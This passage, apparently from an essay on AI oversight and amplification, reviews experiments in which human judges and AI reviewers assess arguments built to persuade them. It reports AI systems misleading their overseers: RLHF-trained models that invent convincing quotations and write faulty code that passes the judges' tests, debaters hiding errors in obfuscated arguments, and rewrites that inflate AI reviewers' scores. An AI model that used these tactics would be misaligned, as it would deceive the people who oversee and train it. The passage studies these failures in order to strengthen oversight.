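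This is better news for overseers than the invented example in the theory section, where a warning only lowered the criterion. The warned participants seem to have used their extra time to look at clues they would otherwise have ignored. Phishing emails often contain such clues, for instance a link that leads somewhere other than the address shown. Sokal's passage on the axiom of choice had a comparable clue, at least for a reader who looked the axiom up. The dog-park paper contained far fewer such clues, so a warned referee would have needed to ask for field notes or look for the author's institute.

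People don't readily seek more information even when they know what they are looking for. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, participants who knew their task was to spot phishing correctly judged about three in four phishing emails and the same share of genuine ones (d′ of about 1.35, criterion of 0). They chose to seek more information for only 8% of the phishing emails and 7% of the genuine ones. An overseer who is allowed to consult assistants might do so just as rarely unless the design requires a check.

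The phishing result also comes from one role-play with ordinary fakes. Participants with formal training in information systems did worse overall, so experts may not respond to warnings in the same way. Still, referees who get no warning are probably easier to fool than overseers who get one, at least with faults that are visible in the text. To that extent, hoaxes on referees overstate how vulnerable overseers are.

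Warned participants in that study also saw phishing emails within minutes of the warning, whereas an overseer might work for months without seeing a bad input.

### Base rate

In a visual search task, people look for a target among distractors, such as a letter T among Ls or a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people often miss targets that rarely appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making the target rarer, with no other change, can raise the share of targets that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%.

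A meta-analysis combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a task in which about half the displays contained a target with one in which far fewer did, most often between 2% and 5%. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but sensitivity didn't clearly change. Results for radiologists and security officers were not clearly different from those for novices. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because larger studies found smaller shifts, which can indicate publication bias. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons also lacked usable data.

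A searcher with a d′ of 2.56 and a criterion of 0 catches 90% of targets and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other displays. If the criterion rises to 0.9, the searcher catches only 65% of targets, but false alarms fall to 1.5%. Raising the criterion isn't necessarily a mistake. At a base rate of 2%, the formula in the theory section gives this searcher a best criterion of 1.5 if misses and false alarms do equal harm, and close to 0 if a miss does about fifty times as much harm.

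High stakes don't seem to keep people from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners, two groups that presumably know how much a miss can matter.

A warning may therefore lose its effect. An overseer who is warned that answers may be deceptive and then reads a thousand honest ones has good evidence that deception is rare. Referees are already in this position, since few of them knowingly encounter a fabricated paper. Any advantage an overseer has over referees early in training, when bad answers are common, would shrink as the model improved.

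Feedback can make the effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A developer who promptly told an overseer that each approved answer had been fine would teach the overseer to expect no faults.

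Without feedback, the drift can go the other way. In some experiments where people sort borderline cases into categories, they lower their criterion for a category as clear examples of it become scarce, and begin to include milder cases. In visual search, withholding feedback has weakened or removed the low-prevalence effect but has not reliably reversed it. An overseer who decides whether arguments are misleading is arguably sorting borderline cases and may never learn the right answers, and so might become too harsh as bad arguments become rare.

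Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including slower responses and pairs of searchers working together. The only one that increased detection was inserting short bursts of searches with common targets and feedback into long stretches with rare targets and no feedback. The bursts also raised false alarms, as we would expect if they lowered the criterion. We could give an overseer similar bursts of planted faults.

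The choice of planted faults would matter. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed displays containing known targets in with ordinary ones and told searchers afterwards whether they had found those targets, which reduced misses. When people searched for two rare targets, a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Eye tracking showed that searchers directed their attention towards the features of the letter planted most often, without inspecting more items or changing their criterion. Planted faults might likewise keep an overseer alert to the faults on the developer's list but do little to help it catch others.

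Rewards might also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward reduces the low-prevalence effect, which is some reason to reward overseers for each planted fault they find instead of each answer they read. The developer would also have to penalise false alarms, or an overseer could earn the most by objecting to everything.

Psychologists disagree about whether a raised criterion is the main cause of the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. Such misses would be lapses, which independent rereading can correct. Wolfe's pairs of searchers did no better than individuals, but they worked together, so their searches were not independent.

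Either explanation is less worrying if the overseer is H′, the model that imitates a person. Its attention doesn't wander over a long shift, and if it gives each answer a suspicion score, a developer can choose the score at which it objects. The developer could also collect the person's decisions when bad inputs were common, so that H′ wouldn't learn a bored reader's habits. Neither step would improve H′'s sensitivity.

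These experiments mostly used pictures, and few of them used base rates below 1%. Nobody seems to have tested referees the same way, by changing only the share of the papers they review that contain a planted fault.

### Directed checking

An editor can also ask a referee a narrower question than whether a paper is good, such as whether it says how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. An amplification tree breaks up questions in much the same way, so experiments on such directed checking are especially relevant to it.

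Asking referees to check specific items may do little by itself. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomized trials at medical journals. Some referees received an email that listed ten important items that papers often report badly and asked them to check each one. In the first trial, on reports of clinical trials, the published papers covered 69.3% of the items adequately when referees got the email and 66.6% when they didn't. In the second, on plans for clinical trials, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant. But these trials measured the published papers, so referees might have noticed omissions that the authors never repaired.

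*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) measured detection by 119 early-career researchers, mostly physicians, who had never refereed a report of a randomized trial. Each took an online course and then checked one real manuscript with COBPeer, a tool that breaks a reporting standard into specific questions. The tool covered eight items, such as randomization and harms. Participants also used it to compare the manuscript's main outcome with the registered one, to see whether the outcome had been switched. Two experienced reviewers supplied the reference answers.

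The researchers compared these novices with the journal referees who had reviewed the same manuscripts. The d′ and c values below follow from the published rates.

| Readers and task | Objected when there was a fault | Objected when there was none | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal referees, eight reporting items | 20% | 23% | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Novices with COBPeer, eight reporting items | 86% | 39% | 1.3 | −0.4 |
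| Journal referees, switched outcome | 11% | 2% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Novices with COBPeer, switched outcome | 61% | 23% | 1.0 | 0.2 |

On the eight reporting items, sensitivity was 86% for the novices and 20% for the journal referees. Specificity, the share of sound items that a reader leaves alone, was 61% for the novices and 77% for the referees. Directed checking produced many more false alarms, but d′ also rose, so the novices were not merely readier to object.

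The journal referees did poorly, asking for information about as often when the paper included it as when it was missing. Of the nine items per paper, including the switched outcome, their reports classified an average of 5.03 correctly. The novices averaged 6.39, and a reader who never objected to anything would have got 5.46.

The journal referees may still have been able to recognise an incomplete report, but nobody had asked them to check these items, and the researchers counted silence as approval. The comparison also changed several conditions at once. The novices had training, a tool and a single task, and they knew they were in a study. But each novice worked alone and was told to take no more than 30 minutes, while the journals' figures pool an average of 2.5 referees per paper.

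For switched outcomes, by contrast, the novices' d′ was only slightly higher than the journal referees', and most of the novices' extra detections came from a lower criterion. The numbers are small, since only 36 papers had a switched outcome and the journal referees noticed the switch in four.

The tool also worked better for some questions than for others. When the novices checked whether a paper gave its trial registration, they noticed 89% of the faults and objected to only 5% of the sound papers. When they checked the reporting of harms, they objected to 113 of the 119 papers, including 44 of the 48 that the experts considered adequate. Some of the false alarms reflect a stricter standard, because COBPeer marked an item as incomplete if one required detail was missing, whereas the experts objected only if the gap would seriously hinder someone reviewing the evidence. The experts changed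 only eight of their answers when Chauvin and colleagues asked them to reconsider 372 false alarms from both groups of readers.

Overseers in a tree would work much more like these novices than like journal referees, because each would have a narrow question and little else to do. In this respect, hoaxes and ordinary planted-error trials probably overstate how vulnerable overseers are. Directed checking also helps with omissions, which AI reviewers found especially hard to notice in Litvak's test. A reader who is asked whether the transit forecast includes planned suburbs doesn't have to think of checking for them.

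The false alarms would accumulate in a tree. If each of eight independent checks had a 39% chance of objecting to a sound item, only about 2% of wholly sound papers would pass without an objection. The parent node could not reject everything that drew an objection, so it would have to investigate each objection or learn which checks to trust.

Someone also has to write the questions, and an author who knows them can supply the expected answers. The dog-park hoaxers did this when referees asked for more detail about their methods. For most items, COBPeer's users could check only whether a paper contained a piece of information, not whether it was true. The exception was the comparison with the trial register, a record outside the paper that authors are supposed to file before they have results. Even with that record and a tool that directed them to it, the novices failed to flag 14 of the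 36 switched outcomes.

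## Experiments with human judges facing arguments built to persuade them

The novices who checked for switched outcomes could compare each paper with an official record. An overseer may have only an argument, written by someone who wants it accepted. A few experiments have put people in roughly that position. They differ in whether the judges got a warning, what they earned, whether a critic helped them, and how much effort went into making the arguments persuasive.

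### Argument trees about film reviews

Ought, a research organisation that studied ways of splitting up reasoning, ran the experiment that most resembles an amplification tree and published the results in 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. Whether or not they believed the claim, they then built an argument for it out of subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added rebuttals, which also had to be quotations.

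Each judge saw a single step of the argument along with its rebuttals, but never the review itself. At the top of the tree, judges read the claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Other judges read one subclaim and the quotations supporting it. At least four people judged each step, and Ought collected 2,722 judgements.

Ought combined the judges' assessments of individual steps using a weakest-link rule, which accepts a claim only if the judges find every step of its tree likely to be valid. Ought also tested shorter versions of each tree. Judges saw only the claim at depth 0, the claim with quotations at depth 1, and subclaims as well at depth 2, where trees averaged 4.2 steps.

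| Depth | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 of 26 | 23 of 25 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 24 of 26 | 16 of 25 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 24 of 25 | 14 of 24 | 0.69 |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51. Ought also fitted the rule's settings after seeing the data. It did this separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true. Ought doesn't regard the difference between depths 1 and 2 as established, and some judges at depth 2 had more text available to them.

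The settings determine whose estimate counts when judges disagree, and how high that estimate must be for a step to be accepted. At depth 2, the fitted rule used nearly the lowest estimate that anyone gave for a step, and accepted the step if that estimate was above 23%, so a single sceptical judge could cause a whole tree to be rejected. When Ought instead used the 25th percentile of the estimates and a threshold of 50%, the judges wrongly accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and wrongly rejected 12 of the 24 true ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.4, compared with 1.5 for the fitted rule.

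Listening to the sceptics worked because most judges were inclined to believe. The average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even when the claim was false. A tree made of copies of one trusting person would have no sceptics, which is another reason to use several different people at each node.

If every sceptic has a veto, true claims are more likely to be rejected as trees grow. Only 10 of the 24 true claims passed, with about four steps each. If steps are independent, each step passed about 81% of the time, and a sound tree with 20 steps would pass only 1.5% of the time.

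One of the false claims was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. It had four subclaims:

- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

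None of the subclaims connects the reviewer's excitement to the film's politics, though the claim seems to follow from them. The reviewer was actually pleased that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked the gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because no quotation from the review would show that evidence was missing.

Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims they accepted. AI reviewers had the same trouble with omissions in Litvak's test. In another tree, the claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats". The review made clear in several places that they were older, but the second expert had only 200 characters for a rebuttal. Ought suggested letting critics make their own claims in future.

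Ought did not report whether it paid the judges or told them that about half the claims were false. Its own employees built the false arguments and could not revise an argument after seeing who believed it. The judges therefore faced only mild pressure, more like a planted-error trial than a long search for arguments that would fool them. They still missed many gaps that someone who had read the whole review could have seen. A referee has the whole paper, so in this respect evidence from referees may understate how vulnerable a node is.

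### An adviser who is usually right

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. But when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), they found that on questions testing factual knowledge, participants did best when they asked the model nothing further. Conversations that led to a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those that led to a wrong one.

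Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the others, for a score of 55%. A model gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the ones they don't. If the person uses the model's answer whenever they would have guessed, the pair scores 82%. That is higher than either score alone, but the person caught none of the model's mistakes on the questions they couldn't already answer, which are the ones amplification is meant for.

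Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so the transcripts don't prove that cross-examination was useless. The pattern was also absent from questions about long stories, which participants had no time to read in full.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about difficult two-option questions, and half of them also saw a short argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who also saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not clearly different from the model.

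The second experiment gave people far more time. The researchers hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first estimate and read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate. Half also got a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

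GPT-4 answered about 75% of the questions correctly, so participants would have scored about 75% by accepting every answer. After roughly 1,700 hours of research in total, participants with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%.

The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. They moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But many treated a lack of contradicting evidence as support for an answer. One participant who became surer of a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

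These judges were paid, knew that some answers were wrong, and could look things up, which are three of the advantages overseers are supposed to have over referees. The result gives us reason to expect less from those advantages, at least when the judge is not an expert. Referees usually know their field, while few of these freelancers knew much about surgery or Lojban.

The list of questions was a weak form of help. Subject experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. A better critic might have made a difference, but a model that fails to detect its own mistake can't easily help someone else find it.

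### Two advisers who disagree

A critic has a clearer job in a debate, where it argues that the other side is wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared debate with a single adviser. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Each judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds of discussion with one or two copies of GPT-4o. The researchers told the models which side to argue and that winning mattered more than absolute honesty.

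The single adviser argued for the truth in about half of the 448 sessions.

| Judge's first answer | Side the adviser argued | Sessions | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | False | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | True | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | False | 90 | 18.9% |

An adviser arguing for a falsehood changed the minds of about half the judges who had started out right. Overall, judges rejected the adviser's position in 37% of the sessions where it was false and 16% of those where it was true. These rates give a d′ of 0.7 and a criterion of 0.7, so the judges were somewhat less discerning than the trusting reader in the theory section and about as reluctant to object.

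Judges' final accuracy was 70% with two debaters and 60% with a single adviser. The advantage of two debaters was 15 points among judges with mainstream views and 5 points among sceptics, though the 5-point difference could be due to chance.

Part of this gap may come from removing the judges' bias towards their adviser. If judges with the same d′ had been equally ready to accept and reject, they would have been right about 63% of the time. Hearing the other side also seems to have helped judges tell true claims from false ones, which would account for the remaining seven points. A warning alone might only have removed the bias.

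The comparison has a serious flaw, however. All 68 judges did the single-adviser sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore also had more practice. Their first answers were only slightly more accurate than those in the earlier sessions (63% against 61%), but people chosen for thoughtful engagement probably gain more from a debate, so the true benefit of adding a second debater is probably smaller than ten points.

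Recchia and colleagues raise a different objection to such comparisons. They argue that an adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to beat, whereas a real model would usually choose the side it thinks is right. They knew of no public test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten simply consulting a leading model that chose its own side.

Rahman and colleagues also ran the debates with AI judges, and only the AI judges assessed claims about climate change. On the COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o judges that imitated the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70% for the people themselves. But these imitations agreed with the actual people in only 66% of the debates. They were poor copies, so their higher accuracy is little evidence of what a faithful H′, the model that stands in for a human overseer, would inherit.

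### Pointing at the right fault

A critic can correctly judge that an answer is wrong but misidentify the error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of long solutions to difficult problems, with experts' notes on where the flawed ones go wrong. They used it mainly to test AI models, with people providing a baseline on some tasks.

| Task | Faults correctly identified by experts | By the best model |
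|---|---|---|
| Answers to hard medical questions | 34% | 80% |
| Wrong verdicts on computer programs | 60% | 77% |
| Right verdicts on programs, reached for wrong reasons | 26% | 40% |

The medical baseline comes from a single clinician. Experts did much better on another set, where three clinicians checked solutions about surgery sentence by sentence and identified 85% of the faults. A language model graded all the explanations, and experts often disagreed about what the fault was, so some failures may be due to wording.

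The third task is the most worrying for a scheme with critics. Suppose a critic correctly says that a program is broken but blames the wrong line. If the judge agrees that the program is broken, the critic still earns a reward. Training could then produce critics skilled at making accusations sound plausible, which would be little help with an answer whose fault nobody has guessed. Many of the referees in Baxt's trial also rejected the migraine paper without identifying its main fault, though they were not being trained to do so.

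These models date from 2025, and current ones are probably better critics, but a human judge still has to tell a real fault from a plausible but false accusation.

### Errors that neither side can find

Debate is supposed to make the judge's job easier by narrowing a large disagreement to a small one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI system submits a long piece of code and another claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function, the second disputes one step that calls a library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library is in use. A person can check that quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

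Debate works only if the critic can find the flawed step in an argument. In 2020, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano's *Debate update* described experiments in which people, including hired contractors, acted as debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano revised the rules when they found problems, but a dishonest debater could still often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They suggested that these obfuscated arguments might seriously limit amplification as well as debate.

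Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which one. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, so there must be an error somewhere. But the rules require the honest debater to challenge a particular step, and a random choice has one chance in a thousand of being right. The judge will almost certainly examine a sound step, and the dishonest debater will win.

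The judge can't solve this by distrusting every long argument, because a sound argument with 1,000 steps would look the same. The debaters also can't always write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation that a person could check may be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the version another AI system could check is short.

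A referee who doubts a theorem but can't find the gap in its proof is in a similar position. The referee can report the doubt to the editor, who can ask the author for a clearer proof. But in the basic form of recursive debate, a critic's suspicion doesn't affect the outcome unless the critic can tie it to a particular step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that it does count. In their version, one debater, the prover, still divides the argument into steps. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each step is to be true. The prover must then pick a step and say whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.

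In the example, the estimator could give every step a probability of 99.9%. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 steps are true is only about 37%, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. To defend the argument, the prover has to show that a particular probability is wrong, which it can't reliably do without knowing where the error is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation.

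An argument that depends on all 1,000 of its steps would fail in the same way even if every step were true, unless the prover could show that the estimates were too low. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, which small errors about the steps can't overturn. If every efficient way of dividing up a problem is unstable, the protocol rejects the prover's argument even though it is correct. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly in its main theorem, and three of the co-authors found and corrected the error.

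This partly answers Barnes and Christiano. It protects the judge from errors hidden in the division of an argument, even an unstable one, but not from the judge's own blind spots. The result is also mathematical, whereas the original problem appeared in trials with human debaters and no machine search. Hoaxes, whose faults are often easy to point out, therefore understate this danger.

### Training on people's approval

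Developers routinely train models to produce what people approve of through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. The GPT models in the experiments above had already been trained this way, but those experiments couldn't isolate the training's effect on the judges.

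Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could judge a model's work before and after RLHF. The tasks were to answer two-option questions about long stories and argue for the answer, and to write short programs. For the stories, they trained small models to score well on two kinds of predicted rating, one based on general human preferences and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they had noticed that their evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest ones.

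They then hired 35 freelancers, who had three minutes for each story question, and 10 students, who had ten minutes for each program. The freelancers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. The students could earn up to $9 for a correct and confident verdict.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs rejected, before → after training | Verdicts that were mistaken, before → after |
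|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 53% → 30% | 41% → 48% |
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 59% → 35% | 43% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 70% → 52% | 31% → 46% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs hardly became more correct. In the second row, judges ended up doing worse than chance, which is the negative d′ described in the theory section.

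The students judging programs spent slightly longer on those from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become lazier. But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, so students had to rely on their tests, and the programs often passed every test a student wrote. When arguing about the stories, the trained model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and no longer contradicted itself halfway through an argument.

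Two years later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training gave the models little chance to learn anything except persuasion. The training cut each story off so early that about 87% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The model that assigned the rewards wasn't given the story, so it could score an argument only on how good it sounded.

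Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on the stories with general preferences as the reward, using a newer model and giving both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed near chance. They found milder versions of the problem in the programming task, where the training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often don't have time to read long documents, though the original paper hadn't mentioned this.

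Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human judges, so we don't know how well people would have judged the retrained model's output. They did not dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but their results make it doubtful that ordinary training would cause a model to mislead people as much as Wen and colleagues reported.

A narrower conclusion still applies to overseers. If approval depends only on how an argument sounds, training can teach a model to sound right, and people will then believe more of its wrong answers. When the reward depends on the evidence, a model may do better by being right. The models here trained only on substitutes for the judges' verdicts, yet they still became better at misleading the judges. An amplification scheme would use a similar substitute if it trained a model on scores from H′.

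The hoaxers behind the dog-park paper were rewarded for how their data looked on the page, since their referees had no access to the parks. A developer can give its overseers the evidence, but they also need time to use it. Wen and colleagues' judges had the story in front of them, but only three minutes to read about 5,000 tokens (units slightly shorter than words).

### AI persuaders against human experts

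Today's models are much more persuasive than the small ones in that experiment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 7,000 listeners. In three of them, a listener rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and then rated the proposal again. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

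The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Further coaching narrowed this gap but didn't close it. But the AI systems' advantage disappeared when the researchers made them write messages about as short as the debaters' and at about the same slow pace.

The advantage seems to have come from making more claims. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and a restricted one about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. A persuader's share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

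This study tested persuasion rather than error detection. Listeners gave their opinions on policies that reasonable people disagree about, without knowing whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Nobody warned them about mistakes, or asked or paid them to find any. The near-zero correlation therefore shows how little people notice when, much like a referee who presumes good faith, they aren't checking. It doesn't measure how many false claims a warned overseer would catch.

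The result for restricted AI systems is relevant to low-bandwidth oversight because it suggests that limiting what a model can write reduces its influence. But the restricted messages still averaged 55 words, above the 38-word maximum in Saunders's range, and a typical conversation contained about six of them. They were as persuasive as those of the coached debaters, who moved opinions by nearly ten points. A low-bandwidth scheme would have to prevent a series of short messages from having the same combined effect.

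Among listeners whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would help a voter more than an overseer, because an overseer's score affects training as soon as the overseer gives it.

### Conditions that nobody has put together

| Study | Warning | Pay | Help from a critic | Effort to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
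| Ought | Not reported | Not reported | Short rebuttal quotations | An expert built each argument once |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | Told that some answers were wrong | Freelance pay | For half, questions to research | None beyond the model's usual training |
| Rahman and colleagues | General guidelines | Paid participants | An opposing debater, in the debates | Models told to win |
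| Wen and colleagues | Told to check correctness | More for correct verdicts | None | Models trained on substitutes for approval |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | None | Flat hourly rate | None | Models told to persuade |

Only Wen and colleagues trained models for the task their judges were checking, and those judges had no critic. Rahman and colleagues ran debates, which did provide a critic, but they only instructed the models to win and didn't train them to. Ought's judges worked in a tree, but nobody trained a model against it. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they warned judges about deliberate deception, paid them for each genuine fault they found, gave them a capable critic and the underlying evidence, and then trained a model against their verdicts for many rounds. Such an experiment would need to test the judges on planted errors and sound answers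 at both the start and the end, to show whether they had become less able to tell the two apart or merely more trusting.

These experiments also don't reproduce the low error rate an overseer might face. In every one that asked people to judge correctness, at least a quarter of the answers or claims were wrong, so the judges had frequent reminders to be suspicious. Late in an AI's training, an overseer might see one bad answer in a thousand. No one has tested how well people resist a persuasive argument when they have had no recent reason to expect a false one.

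## AI-written papers and AI referees: what current practice shows

The readers in most of those experiments were people, but after distillation most nodes in an amplification tree would be models that imitate people. Peer review is already moving in that direction, because many referees now use language models to write their reviews. Journals and conferences also receive papers written by models that developers trained partly on human approval. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that wrote complete papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. It concludes that AI can often produce plausible research faster than it can show that the research is correct.

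These AI referees' reviews show how far several models reading the same text notice and miss the same things. But nobody trained the referees to imitate a particular careful person, as a developer would train H′, or trained the models that wrote the papers against these referees for thousands of rounds.

### Reviews that resemble one another

The machine-learning conference ICLR allowed referees to use language models in 2026. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined all 75,800 reviews of the conference's 19,490 papers. Detection software had labelled 21% of the reviews as AI-generated.

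They converted each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and wording, and measured how similar the embeddings were. AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the other reviews, a small gap of about 0.29 standard deviations. This suggests that AI reviews are slightly more generic, but because the comparison is between reviews of different papers, it doesn't show that AI reviews of the same paper agree.

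In a controlled test, Baumann and colleagues generated new AI reviews of 60 of the papers. AI reviews of the same paper were more similar to each other (0.882) than the conference's own reviews were (0.811), a gap of 1.47 standard deviations. The AI reviewers also reused stock phrases. Claude wrote "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1%.

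Part of this larger gap comes from the design of the test, which used very few models and gave them all the same instructions. Embeddings also can't distinguish shared views from shared style. The scores are easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.49 between different AI reviewers but only 0.15 between AI and human reviewers.

### Better scores without new experiments

Baumann and colleagues then gave a model each paper and its AI review, and asked for a version that would score higher. The model could not run any new experiments. One rewrite cost about 25 cents and raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT models did all the rewriting, but the scores Claude gave also rose, by a smaller amount.

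Most of the changes were to style, with more words such as "robust" and "suggests". The more substantial edits mostly added interpretations that the results didn't support. Baumann and colleagues conclude that the scores rose although the science hadn't improved. That seems right about the experiments, but a clearer paper may deserve a slightly better score. They report no human scores for the rewritten versions, so we don't know how much of the 0.45 points a human referee would also have awarded.

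The "grievance studies" hoaxers also revised their papers to suit the referees' comments, but they spent about 330 hours on each paper. Here a single automatic attempt worked on three reviewing models. Baumann and colleagues see this as a sign that models with similar training share their errors. To the extent that they do, hoaxes on human referees understate how vulnerable a tree of models would be. Some authors have tried to manipulate AI reviewers directly, which most conferences forbid.

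### What AI reviewers notice

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' referees and from three AI reviewers, which could open the papers' supplementary files and code. The scientists also identified each paper's best and worst human referees.

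| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human referee | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human referee | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms and had to put the most significant first, which probably makes them look better in the last column than they are. The human referees had no limit and averaged 8.8 criticisms.

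About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no human referee had raised, and 82% of these were correct. Some came from reading the code, which impressed one scientist, who admitted to rarely doing so because it takes so much time. An AI critic that reads code would give an overseer an advantage over most referees.

The AI reviewers also said that papers had left out things they contained. Claude wrote that a study of air quality in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, though the paper described the correction and gave an equation for it. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the reviewers losing details when they had read more than they could hold and had to summarise what they had read so far. A node in an amplification tree works largely from summaries that other nodes have written, so it could easily make the same mistake. In Litvak's test, by contrast,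 AI reviewers failed to notice real omissions.

### What AI reviewers miss together

Kim and colleagues paired every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism of the same paper from another and counted how many pairs made the same point. The share was 21.0% when both reviewers were AIs and 3.1% when both were human.

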